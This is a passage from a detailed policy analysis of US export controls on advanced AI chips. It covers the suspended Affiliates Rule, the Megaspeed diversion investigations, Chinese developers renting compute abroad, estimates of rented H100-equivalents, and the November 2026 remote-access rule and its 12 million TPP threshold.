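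The rule was in force for only six weeks. On 10 November 2025 the government suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, after which the rule would return automatically.

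On 9 November, BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had already extended their trade truce. BIS gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the matching dates make the truce the obvious explanation. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not changed the rule and has not yet considered the public comments on it.

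The delay gives exporters time to prepare, but it also gives listed companies time to sell down their stakes. If the rule returns in January, those companies will have had more than 15 months since its publication to sell.

### What ownership checks cost

Under the Affiliates Rule, a quick check of a customer's name against the government's combined list is no longer enough, because the rule also covers companies that the list does not name. The exporter has to find out who owns each foreign customer, directly or indirectly.

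BIS's official estimate of the burden leaves out most of this. It expected the one-year suspension to reduce licence applications by 245. At its standard figure of 29.7 minutes per application, that saves about 121 hours of form-filling across all exporters. But exporters do most of the work checking customers who turn out not to need a licence. If an exporter has 5,000 foreign customers, the rule covers 50 of them, and an ownership check costs $200, then checking everyone costs $1 million, or $20,000 for each covered customer found. Checking only the 500 riskiest customers costs $100,000. If that finds 40 of the 50, the exporter spends $2,500 for each one found but misses ten.

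Those ten are a serious risk because the rule imposes strict liability. An exporter can be penalised even if it did not know who owned its customer, although ignorance may reduce the penalty, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). Firms also have to pay for screening software, rewrite contracts and review orders due for delivery after the rule returns. Banks and insurers that support exports need similar checks.

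Honest customers can also lose suppliers. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot establish how much, it must resolve the doubt, get a licence or find an exception before it ships. Some exporters will find it easier to drop the customer, which most hurts companies with complicated but innocent ownership, such as joint ventures and firms owned by investment funds.

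The headquarters test is usually easier to apply because the exporter only has to establish where the top company is based. But it puts more of the burden on Chinese-owned businesses that pose little risk. For example, a Chinese-owned hospital group in Singapore that wants advanced chips to analyse scans needs the same kind of licence as a subsidiary of an AI laboratory.

Uncertainty about the Affiliates Rule added to these costs. The Treasury Secretary announced the longer truce on 23 September 2026, but BIS did not publish the corresponding extension of the rule's suspension until the day before the rule was due to take effect again. In the meantime, companies had to assume that it might return, as National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised. Many have now prepared twice for the rule, which may be postponed again.

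### Megaspeed

Ownership tests are of limited use when ownership is disputed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power in South-East Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025 and cites press reports that the company was the region's largest importer. Alibaba is its biggest customer, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so having Alibaba as a customer did not in itself break them.

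Megaspeed was once the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who became a senior Megaspeed executive. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore company owned by a Singaporean, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and in June 2024 it borrowed money from subsidiaries of Alibaba.

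On paper, Megaspeed passed all three tests. It was incorporated in Singapore, its registered parent was also there, and no listed party was known to own half of it. It would have failed the headquarters test if its real parent was a company in China, but nobody has shown that publicly. C4ADS says only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. The loans and Alibaba's business could have given Alibaba influence over Megaspeed, but neither made Alibaba its owner.

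The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* attributes this claim to an October 2025 investigation. It also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025.

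Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all export controls. In December 2025 Nvidia said that its own inquiry had found no diversion, and that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department permitted the later shipments. Its defence of Megaspeed is hard to reconcile with its decision six months earlier to stop selling to the company. The US government disclosed that decision in November 2026 but did not explain it, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

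No authority has publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges against the company in their joint statement of 16 November 2026.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains, so its police are investigating possible false declarations about server purchases instead. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed such offences, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because they judged that she had given inaccurate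 information to play down her role in Megaspeed. The investigation of the company and six other people continues. A conviction for a false declaration would not by itself prove a breach of US rules.

Malaysia's investigation may produce more direct evidence. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to re-export advanced US AI chips from the country. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, the trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix a permit and is working with customs to find out whether any of the company's chips left. A physical count could help, since chips still in Malaysian data centres cannot have gone to China.

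On 23 November 2026, before these investigations had finished, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse licences. The rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that it took place. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

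McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out a provision that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. This seems right for the most powerful chips, but weaker foreign-made ones may still be outside the controls.

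BIS listed the seven companies by name, including Megaspeed's parent and several affiliates. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover any other foreign subsidiary that Megaspeed owns or sets up. The presumption of refusal would not apply to such a subsidiary until BIS added it to the list. Exporters would still have to treat its connection to Megaspeed as a warning sign, and BIS's separate November 2026 rule on remote access may require a licence anyway.

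## Renting chips abroad instead of buying them

Megaspeed's biggest customer, Alibaba, could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, but it could rent them from a data centre in another country, which appeared to be legal until November 2026. Cloud rental is the closest parallel in AI compute rules to the car lease, since the customer gets nearly what a buyer would get and the rule treats the deal differently only because of its form. The evidence on cloud rental is much poorer, because researchers could count leased cars in registration records but nobody has a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent.

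### Why export law did not clearly cover rental

US export law was designed around things that cross borders. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners buys AI chips and rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. The chips stay in Malaysia. The laboratory sends its data and programs over the internet, trains a model on the chips, and downloads the result. The only controlled goods that crossed a border were the chips, and exporting them to a Malaysian buyer generally required no licence.

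Long before the AI chip controls, BIS addressed computing services in an advisory opinion, which is a written answer to a company's questions. BIS (2009) wrote that providing computational capacity is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter if a foreign customer took away data produced on its machines. For a customer that trains AI, that data would include the finished model.

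The opinion had limits. A provider that sent controlled software to a customer was exporting it. A US provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help certain missile programmes, or anyone's chemical or biological weapons. And if BIS had allowed the export of a computer on condition that certain nationals did not use it, the condition still applied when the owner rented the computer out. BIS made an exception to this for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. That exception makes little sense for a customer that reserves thousands of particular chips for years.

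The H200 licences of 2026 also include conditions on remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). BIS could therefore control rental through the chip's licence. But a chip that went to Malaysia without a licence carried no such conditions.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them. The user sends data to the cloud and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* is a think-tank brief on a bill that would give BIS clear authority over cloud services. It cites a third opinion, from 2011, and concludes that BIS did not read its existing powers as covering those services.

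### "For an entity"

The opinions dealt with whether the rental itself was an export, not whether the earlier shipment of the chips needed a licence because of who would rent them. That second question became important with the October 2023 rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly state whether this included chips that a Chinese company would use remotely but someone else would own.

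On a narrow reading, a chip is "for" the company that receives it. On a broad reading, it is also "for" the company whose work it will do. The broad reading is natural if a Malaysian operator orders 10,000 chips to fill a contract already signed with ByteDance. It is harder to apply if the operator buys the chips first, rents them to anyone who pays, and signs a Chinese customer a year later.

BIS's conduct supported the narrow reading. In the same Federal Register notice, it asked the public what additional regulations might be needed to stop customers from using cloud providers to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. The law firm Gibson Dunn called this a "BIS-acknowledged gap" in *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS had also said it was concerned that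 China could use cloud rental to undermine the chip controls. BIS would have had less reason to worry if it thought the new rule already required a licence for such deals. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency can ask for more powers while believing that it already has some.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted renting chips to Chinese customers, but BIS never enforced it. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Otherwise, companies had only the 2023 wording as guidance.

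In November 2026, along with a new rule on remote access, BIS said that the phrase "for an entity" had covered rental since 2023. If that is right, many deals that both sides thought lawfully avoided the rules involved a violation by whoever supplied the chips. The same thing happened to sellers that thought the requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries had lapsed.

### Training in South-East Asia

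Alibaba and ByteDance train some of their latest large language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The newspaper's sources described a steady shift abroad from April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. The companies usually rented from non-Chinese operators that kept legal control of the hardware. An executive at a Singapore data-centre company called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

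The timing fits the switching condition in Section 1. The licence requirement took away the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy freely, so renting became more attractive. But AI companies everywhere were looking for more computing power in 2025, and some of these contracts must have been under negotiation before April. The shift was mostly in training. For inference, Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips at home.

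DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was reportedly an exception because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest restrictions to keep training in China. According to Business Standard, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, later claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their newest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Even if he is right, this would not show that they rented the chips, since they could have used smuggled ones.

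In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 34,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). The price works out at $80,000 per chip, or about $1.83 an hour if the deal lasts five years. Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved computing power under contracts of five to seven years. The Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

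Trade figures are consistent with this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced US AI chips, according to National Law Review. That is surprising for economies of their size, but import totals do not show who uses the chips. US cloud companies alone are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

### The accusations against Moonshot

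In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model it said could compete with the best American ones. Days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is part of the Blackwell generation, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms.

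The accusation combines two kinds of conduct that the law treated differently. If Moonshot bought servers itself, the seller needed a licence wherever the servers were. If it only rented time on someone else's servers in Thailand, whether anyone broke the rules depended on the meaning of "for an entity". Kratsios published no evidence showing whether Moonshot bought the servers or rented time on them.

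Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot did not respond publicly at the time. China's government had rejected similar accusations before, attributing the country's progress to its own research and investment and to international cooperation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios. Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of secretly copying the abilities of an American model. When the Treasury Secretary spoke of possible sanctions that week, he tied them to stolen intellectual property, not rented chips.

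A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the offshore exemption would not cover the deal, because somebody must have brought the chips into China first. At eight chips per server, the deal covered 256 chips, compared with 15,000 in Tencent's Japanese contract.

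### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate. King measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. To calculate an upper bound, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She removes sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. She then subtracts what cloud companies have set aside for the leading US AI laboratories, which leaves 11 million, and sorts through a category of unidentified buyers to reach about 9 million.

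That upper bound is everything on the market, including chips that American banks and European universities rent. For the lower bound, King adds up Chinese rentals that journalists have reported and gets 670,000. She thinks the true number is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. She also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects remote access to account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard took these figures from Nikkei Asia and does not explain how the institute reached them.

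The estimates are easier to compare as shares. IAPS calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60%. This implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting, and that rented chips would make up about 37.5% (0.6/1.6) of the new total.

| Estimate | Method | Rented H100-equivalents | Rented share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
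| Reported rentals | Sum of deals in the press | 670,000 | About 38% |
| Simulation | Repeated random draws of uncertain inputs | About 1 million | At least 44% |
| Ceiling | Everything available to rent worldwide | 9 million | 89% |
| Projection for end of 2026 | Not explained | Not given | 25% |
| Projection for end of 2027 | Not explained | Not given | 33% |

The lower bound on rental therefore gives a higher share than the Institute for Progress's projection. Smuggled chips may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total of roughly 2 million. Adding 670,000 rented H100-equivalents to that total gives a rented share of 25%, the same as the institute's figure for 2026. The match could be a coincidence,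 since the estimates cover different dates, but the percentage depends heavily on what counts as China's own supply.

The projected rise from a quarter to a third is also larger than it looks, because China would go from renting one chip for every three it has at home to renting one for every two. If the stock at home doubled in 2027, rented computing power would have to triple to reach a third.

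Another approach is to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies need and subtract what they own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Epoch's total of 2 million leaves 800,000 that companies might rent. If true demand were 20% lower, that figure would fall to 240,000, so this method cannot yet produce a reliable estimate.

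Even the lower bound is large compared with what China can make. In a Hudson Institute paper, Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. By TPP, that is about 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. If the press reports behind King's figure are right, Chinese companies already rent more computing power than Huawei is expected to produce that year.

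### Leased cars and rented chips

| | Leased electric car | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| What a buyer could not get | A tax credit | The chips themselves |
| Benefit of switching | Up to $7,500 | The extra value of better chips |
| Main costs of switching | No ownership at the end | Long contracts, moving data abroad, risk of being cut off |
| Intermediary | Leasing company that claims the credit | Cloud operator that buys the chips |
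| Who bears the cost of the exemption | Taxpayers | Whoever the chip controls are meant to protect |
| Best data | Monthly registrations of new cars | Press reports and estimates of chip sales |

The car credit has a fixed cash value, but the benefit of renting chips abroad depends on what other chips a laboratory can get. A laboratory that could use Huawei chips at home saves time and money by renting better ones. If a laboratory cannot get enough chips of any kind, the benefit may be the whole value of the model it trains on rented ones. The benefit therefore changes whenever the United States alters its limits on chip sales or China restricts imports.

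Switching to rental is probably easy for most large developers, because they already know how to work in the cloud. Distance matters little for training, since the chips exchange most of their data within one building. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk suggests that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is plausible, though a single comment is weak evidence. A contract of five to seven years is also risky, because the US government might stop the supply of new chips or parts, or the customer might be left paying for old chips after better ones become available at home.

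In both markets the intermediary deals with the rule for the customer. The leasing company claimed the tax credit and passed on most of it. A cloud operator has no credit to pass on, but it can charge more if its Chinese customers have no alternative. If they pay more than other customers for the same chips on the same terms, the difference measures how much of the exemption's value the operator keeps. Nobody has published such a comparison.

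Unlike a driver who returns a rental car, a laboratory that stops renting chips keeps the model it trained on them, which is most of what it wanted from the chips.

No study has isolated the effect of the rental exemption in the way that Allcott and his co-authors did for the lease credit, by separating extra electric cars from leases that replaced purchases. That would require estimating what Chinese developers would have done if they could not rent. Some would have used domestic chips, bought H20s while these were available or turned to smugglers, and others would have trained smaller models. The more that rented computing power replaced other chips, the less the exemption weakened the controls. A total such as 670,000 does not measure the exemption's effect, because it includes rentals that replaced other chips.

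Answering this question would require monthly records from cloud operators of chip type, hours used, price and the location of each customer's ultimate parent company. Researchers could then compare Chinese customers with others in the same data centres before and after April 2025, when the H20 began to require a licence, and July 2025, when sales resumed. Long contracts would slow the response to such a brief change, so new bookings would be a better measure than hours used. Researchers would also need to know what chips the Chinese customers had at home. The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers another before-and-after comparison if someone collects the records.

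### Should rental have stayed open?

Supporters of rental can argue, as supporters of chip sales do, that it keeps customers dependent on American technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country that leads in supplying computing power worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use and can crowd out Chinese suppliers. CNAS was making a general case and did not defend rental to Chinese companies, but its reasoning could extend to them. Large Chinese technology companies still rely on Nvidia's software for most training, and switching to another chip would mean rewriting much of their code. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned BIS that America's lead in cloud services was not guaranteed, noting that China has the largest group of rival providers outside the United States.

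Access to Nvidia's chips has not stopped Chinese developers from preparing to move away from them, though the argument about dependence has some force. DeepSeek plans to train its next generation of models mainly on Huawei chips, according to Business Standard. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips for training and buy domestic ones for inference, so Chinese chipmakers still get customers.

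Rental also leaves the chips where an outsider can inspect them. An operator can count its chips, measure how much each customer uses and end a contract, but a seller can't monitor or cut off a chip it has sold to a company in China. If rental were banned, some customers would probably turn to smugglers, who are much harder to monitor. But Epoch's estimate suggests that smuggling was already substantial while rental was allowed.

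Monitoring was weak. Under the 2009 opinion, providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The US government later proposed "know your customer" checks for cloud providers, as BIS describes, but King knew of no provider that reported its Chinese rentals to the government. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* warns that customers may hide their identity or location, so checks would not be foolproof. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs information from cloud providers even if it does not restrict them. That seems right, because the exemption's main advantage is that rentals can be monitored, and it is hard to defend when nobody monitors them.

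Opponents of rental say that it defeats the purpose of the chip controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China could not have a competitive AI industry without using restricted US chips through cloud services in third countries, importing equipment and memory, and copying abilities from American models. In its paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic also favors limiting Chinese developers' access to computing power, though it competes with them and so has a commercial interest.

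The opponents' strongest evidence is the text of the 2023 rule, in which BIS described its policy goal as "limiting access to advanced computing capability" by companies from China and other embargoed countries. Renting chips gives those companies that access. The controls had also become inconsistent by 2026. BIS capped each Chinese buyer at 75,000 H200s and refused to license Blackwell chips, yet the same buyer could rent any number of Blackwells abroad. Rental was therefore a loophole in the narrow sense, although BIS had known about it for three years and cannot call it an oversight.

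The power to cut customers off is also weaker than it seems. The US government has little direct control over a Malaysian operator that already has its chips, beyond threatening to withhold future supplies. Ending a contract stops only future training runs, because the customer has already downloaded the models from earlier ones.

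## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while BIS collects public comments until 19 January 2027.

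BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

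The rule also restricts two other ways for Chinese companies to get computing power they cannot buy directly. To reduce smuggling, it requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries. It makes it harder for foreign factories to treat a chip as uncontrolled when its designer is based in certain countries. That change affects some friendly countries, including Israel, whose chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on exports of model weights.

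### Who needs a licence

Section 744.24, the new part of the export regulations that deals with rental, applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That person needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' total processing performance. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5.

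The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). No standing licence exception applies, and BIS decides applications case by case.

The threshold depends on how much computing power restricted companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. Their rentals apparently count together, so ten Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre would exceed the threshold.

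Once a data centre crosses the threshold, the wording appears to cover every advanced chip sent there, including chips for other customers. Suppose a Japanese operator has 20,000 H100s and rents 757 of them to Chinese companies, just under the limit. If it rents them one more, its suppliers would need a licence for the next chip they send, even if a Japanese hospital will use it. This notch, of the kind described in Section 1, gives the operator a strong reason to turn away the extra business. The operator could also serve its Chinese customers from a separate site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating Chinese customers from others.

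### The threshold in chips and training time

National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware. The last column below follows from its figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million | Most that stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 222 |
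| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 | 3 |

Tencent's reported Japanese contract for 15,000 B200s comes to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot documents would hold 256 B300s, or 13.8 million TPP. If such servers were in a foreign data centre with no other Chinese customers, they would be just over the threshold, and removing five would bring the total under it.

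To find out how fast a developer could train a model at the threshold, divide the TPP by the bit length of the operations. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP allows 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of that speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷. The time needed for a model that takes *N* operations to train is then

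*time* = *N* / (3 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

For 10²⁵ operations, that is about 33 million seconds, or 386 days. The H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, so it performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits. A developer who could train entirely at 8 bits and keep the same 40% average would need half the time.

| Training compute | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
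| 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The 40% is an assumption. At 50%, the 386 days would fall to 309. But no plausible figure would make it practical to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations while staying under the threshold, since its developer would finish years behind competitors. The threshold leaves much more room for training smaller models, adapting a model that someone else has trained, and inference. BIS says the rule is meant to keep restricted companies below the level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. The rule is better suited to limiting training than inference, because a company can serve users from many small clusters that never exchange data.

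### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay below 12 million TPP by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds together the TPP of "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", even if the link is only digital. If an operator rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, each site provides 4.7 million TPP, but the total is 14.2 million, so the licence requirement applies.

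This aggregation rule works well against large training runs, because chips that train one model have to exchange data. It works less well against a customer that rents from several unconnected operators and gives each a different job, because the published wording counts what a data centre provides rather than the total a customer rents.

Even so, splitting rentals between data centres could save only part of the existing business. King's lower estimate of Chinese rentals was 670,000 H100-equivalents. To keep all of those below the threshold, Chinese companies would have to rent from about 885 unconnected data centres, with no more than 757 H100s from each.

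### Chips that are already installed

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent had left the United States or its suppliers before the rule existed. BIS covers them by treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer. If a data centre in Thailand first serves local customers and later provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, BIS considers that a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

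Exporters must tell buyers about this condition when they ship without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular items or destinations.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so whether they can continue depends partly on how quickly BIS decides.

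An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That would do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it wants and a Chinese customer under contract for several years. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. BIS also does not define the "significant" amount of computing power that triggers the deadline, although it seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

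### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier can avoid liability only if it does not know about the restricted use, which would normally give it a reason not to ask. BIS has tried to remove that reason by expecting suppliers to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to hand them over. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to have known about the restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

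The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country have direct or indirect "ownership or control" of any customer. BIS says this is to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule, the requirement sets no minimum ownership percentage, so a data centre may have to report that a Chinese fund owns 10% of one of its customers. The supplier then has to decide whether this matters. Holland & Knight suggests that BIS is stretching the idea of an ultimate parent to include a company that has control without owning a majority.

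In the preamble, BIS writes that the requirement also covers access for an unrestricted customer that is training models for a restricted company, helping to train them, or "providing SI models" to one. (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order requires agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence.) A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for ByteDance is an obvious case. But "providing SI models" could also cover a French developer that trains a model for its own purposes and sells a Chinese carmaker access to it. BIS is unlikely to want a licence for every such sale, and the wording will probably attract comments.

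These checks depend on information from the party with the most to lose by disclosing it, because an operator can see how many chips a customer uses but cannot easily tell who commissioned the model.

### Did the old rule already cover rental?

In the same document, BIS writes that the 2023 requirement for chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips. On its reading, a chip was also "for" a company based in such a country if the company bought it through someone else, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power.

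The older test depends on one customer's share, while the new one depends on an absolute amount, so they cover different data centres. In these invented cases, one Chinese company rents H100s and no other restricted company uses the site.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | New threshold | Older rule, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 (7%) | 11.1 million | Below | Not covered |
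| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 31.7 million | Above | Not covered |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 9.5 million | Below | Covered |
| 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 19.0 million | Above | Covered |

The third case shows that a data centre below 12 million TPP can still need a licence if it is built for one Chinese customer.

Lawyers dispute BIS's account of how US export controls applied to remote access before November 2026. National Law Review calls that account retroactive. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 and concludes that the controls did not bar remote access before that date. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "contestable".

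BIS's own guidance from May 2025 also casts doubt on whether BIS believed at the time that the main customer's nationality was enough to require a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned that supplying a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance did not say that the customer's nationality was enough to require a licence.

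BIS can fairly reply that the advisory opinions concerned the rental service, not the earlier shipment of the chips. The 50% line is much harder to defend, because nobody could have worked it out from the words "for an entity". A supplier that sold chips to a general cloud provider in 2024 and later learned that a Chinese company used 55% of them could fairly say that it had no warning.

BIS tells companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement. Reporting normally reduces a penalty, but a supplier that reports might be confessing to something a court would find was legal.

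### What the rule leaves out

The rule exempts four kinds of arrangement from one or more of its requirements. It is too new for there to be data on how companies respond, so the claims below about their behaviour are predictions.

**Access below the threshold.** BIS aims to control "significant" volumes of computing power while leaving small customers alone, and requiring a licence for every Chinese company that rents a few servers would overwhelm both BIS and the providers. As safeguards, the rule counts linked sites together and BIS can notify companies individually. The exemption still gives customers a reason to rent from several operators, and operators a reason to stop at 757 H100s. Contracts will probably bunch just below the threshold of 12 million TPP. Researchers could test for that, as Sallee and Slemrod did for cars, but only if somebody collects data on rentals too small to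 need a licence.

The threshold is also fixed in TPP, but training methods are improving, which lets developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. The exemption will therefore become more generous over time unless BIS lowers the threshold.

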